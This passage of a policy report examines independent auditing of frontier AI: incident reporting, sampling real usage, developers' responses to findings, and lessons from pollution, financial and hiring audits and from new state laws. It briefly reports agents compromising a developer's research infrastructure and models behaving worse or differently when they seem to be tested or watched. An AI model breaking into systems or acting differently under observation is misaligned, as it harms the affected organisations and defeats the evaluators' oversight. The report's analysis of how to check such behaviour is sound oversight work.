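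*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck across 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Reviews also contained more comments, whereas He and colleagues found more silent approvals. Part of the difference may be because He and colleagues excluded comments by automated reviewers, which made up about half of all comments at the company they studied.

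### What incident records can and cannot count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of individual events in which AI systems in use caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event together. Much of the material comes from the news. An event gets in only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and makes it public, so the database is more likely to include a car crash than bad medical advice given to one person.

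Incidents inside a developer are even less likely to become public unless the company discloses them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that, besides the Hugging Face break-in, agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

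METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for analysing a developer's internal incidents, in which assessors consider whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. If a developer trains a model not to repeat what it did in a recorded incident, such incidents may stop either because the model has improved or because it now misbehaves in ways that are harder to see.

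Reports from outside researchers depend less on the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, distinguishes independent evaluators from contractors and a company's own staff. The independent group is much larger, has no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly to new problems. But outsiders can report only on what they can access, usually the public product.

Even a complete list of reports would not give a rate. The expected number of reports is

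reports = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a company reports 10 incidents in one year and 30 in the next. If customers used the system six times as much in the second year, and people noticed and reported the same share of incidents, then incidents per use halved. If use stayed the same but better monitoring raised the share noticed from a quarter to three-quarters, the true number was 40 in both years. A regulator that punished the company for the higher count would discourage it from monitoring for incidents.

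To turn its count of incidents into a rate, a developer would have to publish the number of comparable uses. For break-ins by agents, that might be the hours agents spent with access to a network, since including ordinary chats would only make the rate look smaller. The developer would also need to estimate how many incidents its monitors miss. Even without these figures, a confirmed incident shows that something can happen, and evaluators can design a test to measure how often it happens under known conditions.

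### The dispute over sampling real interactions

An assessor could also examine a sample of real interactions instead of waiting for reports. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two researchers who disagree about this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by having people evaluate random interactions, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

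Chiodo's argument is strongest for common behaviour. Transluce found that models can respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. A random sample of customers' conversations avoids this problem because it shows how the model responds to its actual users. With 1,000 conversations, an assessor could estimate to within about 3 percentage points how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of bad advice.

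A random sample will usually miss a rare fault. An assessor who reads 3,000 conversations has only a 3% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000. Automated screening can improve those odds. If a program flags 1% of conversations and catches 80% of the faulty ones, one flagged conversation in 1,250 is faulty, and an assessor who reads 3,000 flagged conversations has a 91% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But somebody has to build the program to look for a particular fault, so it may miss a kind nobody has thought of, which is close to Steinhardt's objection.

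A gradual release would partly answer the objection. If a developer gives a new model to 1% of customers first, an assessor can study their conversations before the other 99% have access. Tests would still be necessary for any fault so dangerous that one occurrence is too many.

Privacy is a practical obstacle, since customers may not want strangers to read their conversations. Johnston and colleagues analysed the Codex logs through an automated pipeline designed to protect privacy. An assessor could check the accuracy of a similar system on conversations shared by volunteers, then submit questions to it and receive only totals.

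If tests reliably predicted behaviour in use, assessors would need less sampling. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison behaved worse in tests than in real use, so a test score can't be read as a real-world rate. A test could still be useful if it ranked models correctly, which evaluators could check by publishing their predicted ranking before release and comparing it with later records. A random ranking of six models has a 1 in 720 chance of being completely correct.

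### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Finding a fault protects users only if somebody acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that this had happened. They collected reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

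| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the 211 adverse findings as concerns they don't share. They counted a response as adequate if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this definition, 86% of the significant-risk findings had no adequate public response. Policymakers took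 up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on. A company might fix a flaw in its next model without mentioning who found it, perhaps because it fears a lawsuit or doesn't want to show attackers where to look. Even a fix as quick as Anthropic's repair of its monitoring would not meet the definition if only the evaluator made it public.

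Suppose companies took proportionate action on a share s of the findings, and publicly documented and attributed a share d of those actions. The study then measured

s × d = 14%

If companies documented every action they took, they acted on 14% of the findings. If they documented half of their actions, they acted on 28%, and if they documented a fifth, on 70%. It is impossible to determine from public records alone which of these is true. The Belfer Center researchers therefore limit their conclusion to the public evidence, in which they say there is little sign that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

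Two features of the sample probably make companies look less responsive than they are. The reports run up to August 2026, so developers had little time to respond publicly to the latest ones. The study could also include only published findings, so it missed problems that evaluators reported privately and developers fixed before release. Exit clauses make companies look more responsive than they are, because a developer that uses one to block an adverse finding also keeps its failure to act out of the count.

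The 25 responses may be overstated too, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Whether a response is proportionate is also a matter of judgement. In August, OpenAI moved work on GPT-6 Astra into more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking skills. The following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. Readers could see this as a well-targeted precaution or as evidence that the company had barely slowed down.

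Embedded evaluators could estimate how often developers act on findings without reporting it. They could choose 30 of the 154 findings at random and ask the companies for evidence of what they did. If 15 of the 30 had led to adequate action, the estimated share for all 179 findings would rise from 14% to 57%, plus or minus about 15 points. Until somebody does this, a hospital that reads about a serious flaw in its chatbot should not assume that the developer has or hasn't fixed it. The hospital should ask which version, if any, contains a fix and who tested it.

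### What a duty to follow up would change

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure for recording and checking how a company responds to an adverse finding. The company would document what it did and why, and send this record to the verification organisation and the body that oversees it. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the correction had not caused related problems.

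The company could still disagree with a finding, but it would have to give reasons. An oversight body could then tell whether the company had fixed a flaw, disputed it or done nothing about it. Today these three cases can look the same from outside.

The amount of retesting depends on how often the flaw appeared. If a chatbot gave dangerous instructions in 20% of attempts, 14 independent attempts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. The verifier would need about 300 such attempts to show that it had fallen below 1%. The verifier should also vary the requests, because the developer might have blocked only the exact wording in the original report.

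Much of this could happen without publishing trade secrets. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, while a business that uses the model would receive only the findings relevant to its own system. The same rule would apply to insurers' evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also propose making the developer's response public, so that readers can judge whether the proposed action addresses the problem. If the details must stay secret, the oversight body could still publish the number of significant findings, how many the developer had fixed, and how many fixes had passed a retest.

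## What audits in other fields show about independence and payment

A developer can respond to a finding only if an assessor is willing to report it. In most audit markets, the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire the same firm, while the people who rely on the report have no say. AI assessment works the same way. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes practices in which developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them.

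AEF-1, the standard for AI evaluators, bars fees that depend on the result, but a lenient assessor may still be more likely to get next year's contract. Let V be the profit an assessor expects from keeping a client, q the chance that somebody detects a softened report, and L the amount the assessor would then lose. Softening the report pays if

V > q × L

If keeping a client is worth $300,000 in profit and being caught softening a report would cost $2 million, the assessor gains financially by softening the report when the chance of being caught is below 15%. A reform can therefore change this incentive by reducing the value of the client's goodwill, making detection more likely or increasing the cost of being caught.

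### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on such reforms comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants in the experiment used certified private firms, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and waste water. As safeguards, the rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical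 textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and lasted two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
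- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

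| Readings just below the particle limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the engineers' findings. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, 81% smaller.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately on the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. The experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome much of that bias, at least when the auditor is reading an instrument.

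The plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre the economists are affiliated with, gives the reduction as 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This was because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up when they expected a truthful report to lead to a penalty. Since the Belfer Center researchers found few adequate public responses to serious findings about AI, more honest AI audits might change little on their own.

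The sample was too small to test the four parts separately. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when it began, but the bonus alone had no control group. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and skip the work if nobody re-checked their reports. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients unless auditors were assigned at random.

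The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment and fixed charges to the whole state, using software so that officials could not choose who audited whom. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then.

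### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment would work in much the same way for AI. A regulator could keep a list of qualified assessors, draw one for each developer and pay the fees from a levy on all developers. But the list would be short, because only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of those specialise in biology or hacking. Gujarat, by comparison, had 42 audit firms available in the first year. An AI assessor also needs weeks to learn a developer's systems. For work that takes this much preparation, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

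Re-checks are harder to copy in AI. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. The closest equivalent in AI is a test score, which a second assessor can check by running the same hacking test on the same saved version of the model, with the same tools and computing budget. This is cheap when a run costs a few hundred dollars, as at Zero Energy, but not when the evidence comes from a laboratory trial like Active Site's. If an assessor concludes that a developer's board takes risk seriously, a second assessor has no measurement to repeat and can only study the evidence and form another opinion.

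Re-checkers would also have to examine a larger share of AI audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and engineers visited a random fifth of all plants, they would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of visiting at least one of the 15. At the same rate, an AI assessor that falsified reports for its only two clients would face just a 36% chance of a re-check. To raise that chance to 96%, re-checkers would have to repeat about four in every five audits.

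Accuracy bonuses could do harm if a regulator copied them directly for AI audits. In Gujarat, the re-check came close to the true level of pollution. But two AI assessors who give up too early will agree that a model cannot break into a network, and a bonus for agreement would reward both. It would be better to pay the second assessor extra for getting the model to do something the first could not, with both assessors reviewing the record to rule out cheating. For audits that look for flaws, the regulator could include some models with deliberately planted flaws and base the bonus on how many the assessor finds.

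### Financial auditors and their overseer

In the United States, companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but in 2002 Congress created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to license, inspect and fine those auditors.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied how investors responded when this oversight began. It reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could compare companies already covered with those still waiting. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under public oversight, which suggests that they found the figures more credible. This is good evidence about investors' trust, but it does not directly show that the audits became more accurate.

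The PCAOB's inspections come closer to measuring audit quality. Its staff select some of each firm's audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits without enough evidence was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. PCAOB (2026) found too little evidence in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but cautions that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

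The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, so each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can encourage better work in such a concentrated market, but argue that recent American history shows it is not enough without oversight. The 26% rate supports them, since these firms often signed opinions without enough evidence even with their reputations at stake and under inspection.

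The fall to 8% is harder to interpret. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by a body that represents the audit profession, describes it as a sign of meaningful progress. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. In the year before the reports came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, although he says this is speculation.

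The published rate depends on how many audits are deficient and on how many of those deficiencies the inspectors find and publish. If the true rate had stayed at 20%, the PCAOB would have had to publish only 40% as many deficiencies as the year before to arrive at 8%. Inspectors still found many deficient audits at smaller firms. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Kramer suspects favouritism towards the largest firms, which these rates don't rule out. A second team of inspectors could settle the matter by reviewing a sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's findings.

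Credit ratings show what can happen when the certifier depends on the company and has little oversight. Issuers of bonds and similar investments usually pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave high grades to many complex mortgage investments that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that point to biased ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged such investments more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In light of the first study, an AI assessor could give the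 final say on an opinion to staff who have no part in winning or keeping the client.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the longest-running legal requirement to audit commercial AI. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

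The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents in the law's first months and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions. Two employers could use the same software in different ways, and only one of them might need an audit.

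This freedom also affects which audits the public sees. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but an employer with a worse result could keep the audit private or decide that the law did not apply. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

New York City did little to catch violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 may turn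 out not to be violations, but the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In effect, the Comptroller re-checked the department's work, which cost far less than repeating the audits would have.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Narrow scope would be a different problem with AI developers, because the companies that build the most advanced models are well known and could hardly claim to be exempt altogether. A developer could still argue that the law didn't cover an internal model or a customised version, and an auditor might never hear of that model.

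A bias audit is also easier than a capability audit, because the auditor counts what a tool did with past applicants and doesn't have to find out the most it could do. The count can still mislead if the records are incomplete. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.85. If it also rejected 200 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.71. More complete records would solve that problem, but no records can show that a model lacks a skill that nobody has tried to bring out.

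The two kinds of audit are more alike in the problem of access. Most employers lease their hiring tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A capability audit law with the same gaps would leave the developer to settle these questions when it chose an assessor.

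### Who should pay and who should choose

Pooled fees would make assessors less dependent on any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

A pool also has drawbacks. Its operator has to set the fee, and a fee below the cost of the work would recreate Gujarat's old problem. A generous flat fee rewards an assessor who does the minimum, unless somebody checks the work. And if developers can still choose the assessor, pooled payment does little to reduce the temptation to please them, because the assessor depends on them for the next assignment.

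*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York State's AI safety law, argues that rules on conflicts of interest are not enough as long as developers choose their own assessors. The Gujarat results support this, since auditors there misreported on a large scale despite certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off.

Developers know their systems, which is the best argument for letting them choose their own assessors. The Frontier Model Forum wants the timing and depth of an assessment to fit the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. A random draw could send a biology specialist to test hacking skills. A regulator could avoid this by drawing only from assessors with the right expertise and letting the developer object to one of them for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. The draw would hardly be random with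 only two or three candidates, but the developer still couldn't reward leniency with another contract.

Cooling-off periods limit the rewards that an assessor's staff can expect later, such as a job with the developer. The objection is that AI companies are among the main employers of people with these skills, so a long wait could discourage good candidates from becoming assessors. Rotating whole firms has a drawback too, because each change loses knowledge. In 2002, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making American companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but its auditors still misreported.

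### Overseeing the assessors

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises a September agreement between the White House and leading AI companies because it calls for independent assessments without stating who is qualified to carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter accreditation rules, but the agreement does leave these questions open. One developer could hire a demanding assessor and another a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and both could say they had kept their promise. In Europe, the *Position Statement* from the think tank interface calls for the European Union's AI Office to accredit and supervise evaluators.

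Accreditation can keep out unqualified firms, but the auditors who misreported in Gujarat were certified. An overseer also has to inspect finished work, as the PCAOB does, and withstand pressure from the industry. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, whose deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. Kramer has no evidence that they intervened, but he wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about their former firm. AI oversight is likely to have the same problem, because people who understand the work well enough to oversee it will often have worked for a developer or an assessor.

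An overseer of AI assessors could guard against this by publishing its rules on who must step aside from a case, and by letting an outside body re-inspect a sample of its cases, as the Comptroller did in New York. It could also keep its inspectors' draft findings and give the outside body access to them, so that body could ask who had removed a finding from the final report and why.

### Liability and safe harbours

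Liability would give an assessor more to lose from pleasing the developer, for example if a hospital could sue for damage caused by a report that ignored obvious evidence. But an assessor with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, whether the damage is $10 million or $10 billion. The threat of lawsuits could also lead assessors to write opinions too narrow to be useful, or to refuse to examine the riskiest models.

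Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify AI developers. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a certificate would help a developer in court but not shield it completely. This legal benefit gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the certifier under such schemes.

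LawAI proposes compulsory insurance instead. An insurer pays when a model causes harm, so it has a financial reason to want a strict assessment. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy.

New York's hiring law has the opposite problem because it offers no safe harbour. An employer that publishes a poor impact ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, while one that publishes nothing may face no consequences. A narrower protection could help, in which courts would not treat a published audit as sufficient proof of wrongdoing but would still hold the company responsible for any harm that other evidence established. Some victims would find it harder to win their cases, but they would also be able to read audits that companies now have good reason to withhold. A safe harbour that excused the harm itself would be much harder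 to defend. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

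## The assurance market: size, laws, standards and insurance

AI assurance contributes about £1 billion a year to the British economy, but probably very little of that comes from testing the most advanced models. Much of the industry's work is advice, training and software tools for companies such as banks and drug makers. New laws and voluntary agreements are starting to create demand for checks on the developers of advanced models, though most call for something narrower than a test of what a model can do.

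### What the £1 billion includes

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology department, DSIT, estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain and employed 12,572 people. Their combined gross value added, which is the value of their output minus what they spent on goods and services from others, was an estimated £1.01 billion.

| Type of supplier | Firms |
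|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The specialised companies account for £0.36 billion, just over a third of the total. Developers are the largest group, so much of the market consists of companies that also build AI.

DSIT counts as assurance both technical tools for assessing AI systems and the consulting, training and procedures that help companies plan their own checks. A consultant who helps a bank write an AI policy therefore counts the same as a laboratory that tests whether a model can hack the bank's systems. The count excludes charities, universities and research institutes because they don't sell their services commercially. Non-profit evaluators like METR do some of the deepest work on advanced models, but a British equivalent would not appear in the figures.

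The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the economic estimates, and other firms surveyed 1,347 business leaders, interviewed 30 more and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. The estimates are rough. For example, DSIT puts the share of suppliers based in London between 47% and 69%. The UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 companies in its foreword, then says a few paragraphs later that the same research identified 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The smaller number presumably reflects a narrower definition, which the roadmap doesn't give.

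A comparison with the whole AI industry also suggests that the definition of assurance is broad. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that British AI companies employed 86,139 people and produced £11.8 billion of value. If both studies are right, assurance employs the equivalent of one person for every seven in the AI sector. That is hard to believe unless "assurance" includes a lot of routine testing and advice. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* used a much narrower category and found 66 firms that provide cyber security for AI systems. These firms mostly protect AI from attackers rather than test what attacks an AI could carry out.

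None of these studies gives a separate figure for testing advanced models, but a rough calculation suggests that this business is probably small. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit, the second of their four levels, at $1 million or more. If six leading developers each spent $5 million a year on outside audits, the total would be $30 million, a few per cent of the British figure alone.

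In DSIT's survey, 94% of British businesses knew about performance testing and compliance audits, but only 35% knew about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation. Members of the public said they would look for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a quality mark. A seller can satisfy both groups with a respected badge, even if the work behind it would not detect a dangerous capability.

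Forecasts of the market's growth depend heavily on their assumptions. DSIT calculated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, or roughly 18% a year. Less than a year later, the roadmap forecast £18.8 billion by the same date, assuming that Britain removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year. For comparison, DSIT values Britain's mature cyber security assurance industry at nearly £4 billion. Both forecasts are best read as illustrations of what steady growth would produce, since neither is based on signed contracts.

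Demand for AI assurance is weak even in some high-stakes sectors. Knack, Shute and Ashurst found in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026) that several factors limit both supply and demand in that market.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers modelled the law, SB 315, on earlier ones in California and New York. Those laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

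According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audit requirement applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. The law would not cover a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computation.

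Audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year later than legislators first planned. The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which requires the developer, among other things, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

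A developer could pass such an audit with a weak capability test. Suppose it promises in its framework to test every new model on a simulated company network, with a limit of 10 million tokens, and the model fails. If the auditor confirms that the test took place, that the result is genuine and that the right manager saw it, the developer has done what it promised. But the same model might get much further with 100 million tokens, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in AISI's tests. A good auditor would point this out, but under the law the audit is mainly a check of compliance.

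The law is stronger on verification. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. They must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain every material departure from the rules and describe their methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Outsiders who now have only the developer's word that a test took place would have an auditor's independent opinion on whether it did.

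Financial auditors can use their detailed standards for gathering evidence to check whether a company followed its procedures, but they have no accepted standard for deciding when testers have tried hard enough to make a model succeed.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A first fine could cost less than a thorough audit, although the developer would also have to explain the violation to its customers.

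Developers may have more trouble finding auditors than paying them. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. It advises developers to start looking now and suggests that firms with experience in cyber security audits might learn the other skills they need by 2028.

### Laws that regulate auditors

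Lawmakers in California and Virginia have focused first on the organisations that sell AI audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from the Transparency Coalition, describes two bills that California legislators passed this year. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the bills. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

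Neither measure requires a developer to buy anything. A register is useful mainly to people who already need an auditor, so the measures' effect depends on whether something else creates that need. A register could also reduce the supply of auditors if the state defines "AI audit" broadly enough to cover university researchers who test models without a client. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and the coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

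| Source of demand | What a developer has to buy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly compliance audit | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Passed by legislators |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing | Passed; licensing proposals to follow |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluations of models, with exceptions | Voluntary |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; deadline for hiring is 31 December 2026 |

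The European Union comes closest to asking for outside tests of capability. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to test their models internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

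A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage leads to fewer evaluations instead of delayed releases.

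### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump on the control of advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

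The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By the end of December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timeline for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

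The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. An auditor needs criteria to judge against, so one who starts in December may have to wait for them or help write them, and helping would compromise the auditor's independence. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even a short AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks, so some board committees will probably hold their first review without any outside findings.

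The auditor's task is also vague. Under the September text, the auditor would assess whether the controls work, while the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". A review of the company's procedures could meet the first description. The second suggests continuing tests of the models themselves, which would require different staff and much deeper access.

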